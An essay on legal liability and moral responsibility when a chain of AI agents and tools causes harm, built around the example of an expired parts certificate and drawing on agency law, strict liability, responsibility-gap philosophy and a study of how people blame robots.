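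The Restatement (Third) of Agency has a clear rule on delegation between people. An agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's actual or apparent authority, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a company's human buyer hires an incompetent inspector to help with the job, the company can recover its loss from the buyer.

When the purchasing agent is software, nobody is in the buyer's position. If the agent hands the certificate check to another company's agent, the first half of the rule still makes sense, because one can ask whether permission to buy parts included permission to involve outsiders. The second half doesn't, because the agent has no money and can't owe anyone a duty. The purchasing company bears the loss unless it has a claim against the firm that built its agent or the company that supplied the other agent.

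Srinivasan suggests a rule that could fill this gap, under which courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. Her alternatives are to make all the developers liable for the full loss, or to divide it according to fault. The presumption lets the injured person identify a defendant without first reconstructing the handoffs. But that developer may have had little to do with the problem. In the purchasing example, the company might have bought its agent from a small firm and then written the blocking rule itself. The firm would have to prove this, though the company would hold most of the evidence.

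### Moving the loss by contract

Suppliers can use contracts to avoid paying for much of the harm their software causes. A disclaimer denies responsibility for certain losses, a cap limits what the supplier pays, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider in Alice's case used a similar term for consumers.

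IMDA's group worried that if every supplier did this, the losses would fall on the customers at the end of the chain, who understand the system least. A warning helps a customer only if it is specific enough to act on. The purchasing company would have known which check to add if the supplier had warned, "This tool doesn't compare expiry dates with today's date." A general warning such as "Agents may behave unexpectedly" gives the company no new information, but the supplier may later cite it as proof that it warned the customer.

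These terms don't bind the injured person, who never agreed to them. Suppose a court awards that person $1 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the purchasing company, 40% to X, and 5% each to Y and Z. If the law makes all four jointly and severally liable, the injured person can collect the whole amount from the company. The company can then claim contributions of $400,000 from X and $50,000 each from Y and Z, which would leave it with a loss of $500,000.

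If X's contract caps everything it owes the company at $20,000, including contributions, the company's loss rises to $880,000. The injured person still receives $1 million. If the company goes bankrupt before paying, the injured person can demand the whole sum from X, regardless of the contract. X might hold an indemnity from the company, but it would recover little from a bankrupt company.

Some American states limit a defendant's liability to its own share, at least for some kinds of loss. In those states, X would owe only $400,000, and the injured person would lose $500,000 if the company couldn't pay. The customer's contract would still be irrelevant to the claim against X.

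The law also limits what a contract can do between the parties themselves. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which is based on a British law of the same name, a business can't exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, an exclusion has to be reasonable. The EU directive doesn't let manufacturers exclude their liability to an injured person at all. These rules don't stop one large company from agreeing to bear another's losses, which can be sensible if the company taking them on is better able to prevent them or insure against them.

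A disclaimer can occasionally affect people outside the contract. IMDA's group noted that it may influence whether a court finds a duty of care, or how far that duty extends. If X had told the purchasing company in writing that its tool was unsuitable for safety-critical parts, X could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the company had misused the tool. This defence rests on what X did to prevent harm, so it doesn't depend on whether the injured person had a contract with X.

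### Negligence, strict liability or shared liability?

The group compared negligence with two versions of strict liability. In the first, the law would name a single company to compensate victims, and that company would then recover what it could from the others. In the second, victims could claim from any company in a defined set, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, and those companies would divide the cost among themselves.

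| | Negligence | Strict liability for one named company | Strict liability for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | Any party that the victim proves was careless; otherwise nobody | The named company | Whichever member the victim chooses |
| What the victim must prove | Duty, breach, causation and a foreseeable type of harm | That the system, or a defect in it, caused the harm | The same, without showing whose component failed |
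| Who has to trace the fault | The victim | The named company, if it wants its money back | The members of the group |
| Who gains a reason to take care | Parties whose carelessness a victim could prove | The named company, and suppliers it can put pressure on | Each member, roughly in proportion to its expected share |

The last row matters because sharing a loss can weaken the reason to prevent it. Suppose X could spend $350 on a change that would reduce the expected harm from $1,000 to $200. The change is worthwhile because it prevents $800 of expected harm. If X is strictly liable for all the harm, it saves that $800 and will make the change. If X always bears 40% of the harm, it saves only $320, which is less than the change costs, so it won't.

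A negligence rule can work better here. X pays nothing if it was careful and 40% of $1,000, or $400, if it was careless, so spending $350 on the change is worthwhile. But this works only if victims can prove that X was careless. If they succeed half the time, X expects to pay $200 for being careless and will skip the change. Negligence depends heavily on good records, and strict liability for a group of companies depends on contribution shares that reflect how careful each member was. The proposal to base those shares on control would help only if courts also looked at how each company used its control.

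Some of IMDA's members objected that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies the same. It would in a single lawsuit, but a careful company should face fewer lawsuits. Their concern about users is more persuasive. If Alice never had to pay for anything her agent did, she would have less reason to give it sensible instructions.

They also feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of some markets. One could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, cap the amount, or limit how far along a chain of consequences it extends. In Alice's case, a limit of one step might cover the cloud provider's downtime but exclude the customers who suffered identity theft. Such a limit would make the liability easier to insure, but it would leave out the people least able to protect themselves. For catastrophic risks, the panel that Keith reported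 on discussed mandatory insurance like that required by the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share any accident costs above their coverage.

For the purchasing example, the choice of rule might not change much, because the company was probably negligent anyway. The choice matters more if every party took reasonable care, because the injured person then gets nothing under negligence, whereas a company has to pay under a general strict liability rule. The EU directive falls between the two, because it lets a manufacturer avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defence. The defence probably wouldn't help X, since anybody could have discovered its tool's fault by testing it with an expired certificate.

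## Is anyone to blame if no one could have known?

Strict liability could get the injured person paid without anyone deciding who deserves blame. Blame is harder to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had enough control over what they did and knew enough about what they were doing.

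In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on whether he was aware of four things: that he was starting the treadmill with her on it, that this was wrong (or had the features that made it wrong), that she might get hurt, and that he could have left the button alone. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was itself his fault.

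A true belief can be enough for blame, even if it falls short of knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't know that he had bought arsenic. But he believed it and was right, and nobody would excuse him. Likewise, a purchasing manager who believed a rumour that the certificate had expired, and let the order go through, couldn't use a lack of knowledge as an excuse. In the original purchasing example, though, nobody at the company suspected anything.

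### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines leave some harms with nobody who meets these conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal behaviour and the manufacturer answers for defects.
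3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, and nobody can read those rules off a neural network. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. People often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has better information than they do.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

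Matthias adds that we can't simply stop using such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

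The third step is the weakest part of the argument, because it treats a failure to predict one event as a loss of control over the risk. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict a lift's performance statistically, but rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Yet we often blame people for risks they know only as statistics. We blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian, for example, even though he couldn't predict that he would hit anyone. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

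The argument applies even less well to Vendor X's tool, because a simple test would probably have exposed the fault, whether or not anyone could explain it.

Some harms have no culprit even when the technology is simple. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition to separate a responsibility gap from this kind of accident. There is a gap when something that can act, but that we don't hold responsible, does something nobody else is fully responsible for, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

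On this definition, whether the order leaves a gap depends partly on whether the purchasing agent's model received the expiry date. If it did, a human buyer who had placed the same order would be to blame, so there is a gap unless someone else is fully responsible. If the application passed on only the word "valid", a human buyer would have had an excuse too, so there is no gap, although whoever configured the application may have to answer for leaving out the date.

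### Many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when no machine learning is involved. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996.

Suppose an engineer at X assumed that customers' software would compare expiry dates with the calendar. An engineer at the purchasing company assumed that "valid" meant the certificate was still in force. A third person, who wrote the blocking rule, assumed that two checkers must be safer than one. These are all easy mistakes to make, and none looks bad enough to justify blaming anyone for a serious injury. A Shapley value would still give each contribution a share, but it measures how much the contribution affected the outcome, which can be a lot even when the act was innocent.

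Two common responses are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the whole group. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to assess each person separately, by what they caused and whether they acted voluntarily, and then to examine their excuses. In the purchasing example, this might show that one person is to blame for an untested tool and another for a weak rule, while nobody is to blame for the injury itself. All of them would offer the excuse that they didn't know.

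### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance doesn't excuse people who are at fault for being ignorant. In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) defends the principle that people who act from ignorance are culpable only if they are culpable for the ignorance itself. His earlier notes, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), illustrate how much this depends on what we expect people to find out. They describe Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He is to blame for not knowing where he was, and therefore for trespassing, if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand, but nobody expects walkers to do that.

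Someone isn't necessarily to blame for not knowing something just because it was easy to find out. Suppose Ed has a detailed map of the property lines in his backpack but doesn't know it's there. He could check it in seconds, but he has no reason to look. On the other hand, experts who make high-stakes decisions may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely hard to find out.

The expiry date was a bit like the map. It was already in X's response, and the engineers who built the application could have used it with a few lines of code. They can claim Ed's excuse only if they had no reason to look for the date. If X's published schema listed an expiry field, they had a reason.

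An engineer might also have read the schema and forgotten the field. Some philosophers hold that people act knowingly only if they are thinking of the relevant fact at the time. Others object that a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy. They add that, on the first view, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing.

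### Does blame have to begin with a knowing wrong?

If people are to blame for their ignorance, it is usually because of something they did or failed to do earlier. John might have thrown away the operating booklet without reading it. But if he didn't realise he needed to read it, we have to ask whether that was his fault too.

In 2004 Rosen built a sceptical argument on this regress, and *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick 2008) reconstructs the argument in ten steps. People who act wrongly either know at the time that they have most reason not to, or are ignorant of something that matters. If they are ignorant, they are to blame only if their ignorance came from an earlier wrong for which they are to blame. The same question arises about the earlier wrong, and so on. The chain supports blame only if it ends with someone who knew better and went ahead anyway, which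 philosophers call akrasia. *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness* quotes Rosen as writing that "our first sin must be a knowing sin." He thinks we can never be confident that such a moment occurred, since people may have talked themselves into believing that they were doing the right thing. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about who is to blame.

FitzPatrick finds the last step exaggerated. When he eats his third helping of Belgian chocolate ice cream in a week, he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't. But this justifies blame only in cases of akrasia, where people act against their own better judgment, and many people who behave badly think they are behaving well. His main example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman from *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his methods are acceptable.

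FitzPatrick responds by asking what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do about his ignorance. Potter could have learned better, and people around him disagreed with him, but he dismissed them out of arrogance and complacency. As an educated businessman, he would have seen the danger of taking all his interest-rate forecasts from one firm with a stake in the answer, so he could have seen the danger of taking his morals from his friends. FitzPatrick thinks this is enough to make Potter's ignorance culpable, even if Potter never knowingly did wrong.

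Neil Levy objects that this is impossible for Potter. Levy thinks it is reasonable to expect people to do something only if their own reasoning could lead them to do it. Potter doesn't think he is arrogant, so from his point of view he has no reason to reconsider.

Levy's objection has some force when a person has no inkling that anything is wrong. Alexander Guerrero takes a position between the two. He argues that people who realise an act might be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, because we should be cautious when we aren't sure whether we will harm someone. On his view, blame requires some awareness of the risk, but no one in the chain has to have knowingly done wrong.

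### The manager and the engineer

Suppose a procurement manager chose X's tool after an impressive demonstration and never tested it on an expired certificate. Suppose an engineer then wrote the rule that blocks an order only if both checkers flag it.

On Rosen's view, they are probably blameless. The manager thought the demonstration was enough, and perhaps nobody had ever taught her how to test software. The engineer thought the rule struck a fair balance between safety and delay. Unless one of them knowingly cut a corner at some point, the chain never leads back to an act that either of them knew was wrong.

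FitzPatrick's test is stricter. If the manager would never buy a lathe without a trial run, she understands why people test equipment. The company's files were also probably full of expired certificates. The engineer knew that one objection wouldn't stop an order, since that was the purpose of the rule. The engineer could also have worked out in a minute that two checkers under this rule stop fewer bad orders than one equally good checker that can block orders.

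Levy's objection doesn't help them much, because the company paid for two checkers, which people don't usually do unless they suspect that what is being checked is sometimes wrong. So Guerrero's condition is probably met as well, at least for the engineer, who was writing a rule for handling bad reports.

Some details would shift the blame even if the software stayed the same. If the manager asked for a week to test the tool and her boss refused, the boss deserves more of the blame. If the engineer wrote the rule for stationery orders and a colleague later reused it for machine parts, the colleague should have reviewed it again.

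We would have to change the example in several ways to make it a case in which no one could have known. Suppose X's tool had read thousands of certificates correctly, the application compared every date with the calendar, and either checker could block an order. Suppose also that a smudge made all three models read an expiry year of 2026 as 2028. Everyone involved would have done what we could reasonably expect of them. If a careful human inspector would have read the date correctly, and we would blame an inspector who misread it, this is a genuine responsibility gap.

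### Closing the gap

One reply to Matthias is that the people who build and deploy learning systems know they are unpredictable and use them anyway. List thinks unpredictability alone doesn't absolve them. Similarly, the owner of a dog that sometimes bites isn't excused because he didn't know whom it would bite.

But people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for taking it, even though they may have been right to. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They knew the program would frighten some healthy patients, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. The users of the smudged certificate's pipeline could defend themselves in a similar way. They knew some bad part would eventually get through, and they had reduced the risk as far as anyone could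 ask.

People can also take responsibility for harm that wasn't their fault. A careful driver who injures a pedestrian may feel terrible, and perhaps should, because his own actions caused the injury. Rosen calls this feeling "agent regret", a term he takes from Bernard Williams. Similarly, the head of purchasing could visit the injured person, apologise and find out what went wrong.

This would be decent, but it would not close the gap. Rosen distinguishes agent regret from guilt, and he claims that the pedestrian is morally obliged to forgive a driver who was neither reckless nor negligent. It is also unclear how anyone could demand such a gesture from an unwilling company.

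List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what the systems do, backed if necessary by insurance or other assets. An injured person would then always have someone to turn to. The objection is that appointing someone to answer for a harm doesn't make that person deserve blame for it. List quotes Robert Sparrow, who makes this point about autonomous weapons. If the officer who orders their use must answer for everything they do, he will sometimes answer for things he couldn't control.

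The arrangement is fairer if the appointed person accepted the role freely and can refuse to deploy the system. A head of purchasing who can insist on tests before signing has control over the risk, while a clerk whose job description makes them responsible for the agent may have none.

### Blaming the company or the software

Perhaps we should look beyond individuals for someone to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List, following Philip Pettit, thinks the company itself should have been held responsible. On this account, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs or reasonable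 access to it, and controls its choices.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions, and the purchasing company probably does. It had reasonable access to the expiry date, which is enough for List's knowledge condition even if no employee ever saw the date. But X, Y, Z and the purchasing company have no shared way of making decisions, so the pipeline as a whole is not a group that can be blamed.

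List argues that a company can be to blame if it can respond to moral reasons as a whole, even if it has no conscience apart from those of its staff. Blaming the company doesn't let them off, because they remain responsible for their own parts in carrying out, authorising or designing what it does. This argument works well for the ferry company, whose procedures were bad throughout. It doesn't help with the smudged certificate, because the company did nothing wrong there either.

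List sees no reason in principle why software couldn't meet the same three conditions, though he wrote in 2021 that existing systems did not. Language models can now discuss whether an order is safe and defend their answer when challenged, which is part of what he required. It is much less clear that the reasons they give determine what they do.

List also warns against assigning responsibility just because we want someone to blame. If a hurricane causes enormous damage and no human is at fault, the hurricane doesn't become responsible. And holding software responsible too readily would suit companies that want to make risky decisions and then blame the algorithm.

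### The nearest human

If nobody clearly deserves the blame, it may fall on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

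Suppose the purchasing company wants a human to answer for every order, so it makes an employee approve them all. She gets 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. Her screen shows the part number, the price and the word "valid". After the injury, investigators find her name beside the order. She pressed the button, but like John with his light switch, she had a false belief about what she was doing. In her case, the company had caused that belief.

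An approver won't always have an excuse. If the screen had shown the expired date in red and she had only five orders to review, it would be fair to blame her for missing it. But that kind of approval is expensive. Matthias similarly points out that the cancer program would be unnecessary if an expert were available to confirm every diagnosis. A company may therefore be tempted to choose a cheaper form of human oversight that records an approver's name but provides very little control.

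### Whom do people blame?

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how readily people blame a machine. Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of 12 versions of a story and rated how much blame its main character, Jarvis, deserved. In the story, Jarvis treats a farm's potato fields with a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. The weather either makes the pollution much worse, so that many people fall ill, or dilutes it, so that nobody does.

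After setting the other factors aside, what Jarvis knew accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent Jarvis was for about 4%. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. When the story stated that the robot knew, they generally agreed that it did, even when Stuart and Kneer let them say instead that it merely "had information". So these participants, at least, don't seem to have meant "knew" as shorthand for "had information".

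The results for harm were stranger. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when luck prevented any illness. This second difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look harder for a responsible human once someone has suffered. Their experiment couldn't test this, because they asked participants only about Jarvis, not about the robot's maker or owner.

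This experiment used one story about one agent, and participants were told whether the agent knew. In the purchasing example, they would have to decide what X's tool, the purchasing agent and the two checkers knew before they could blame anyone. Other experiments have also had contrary results. Stuart and Kneer note that Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions.

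If Stuart and Kneer's explanation is right, the employee who approves 400 orders a day has reason to worry about being blamed, since she is the first human anyone will find. Their results couldn't show that she deserves blame, because popular attitudes don't settle whether a person is a proper target of it. Stuart and Kneer accept this about machines, although they think widespread attitudes may eventually acquire moral and legal significance of their own. The employee's lawyer would have good reason to study how juries assign blame, but would also need to show the jury what was on her screen.
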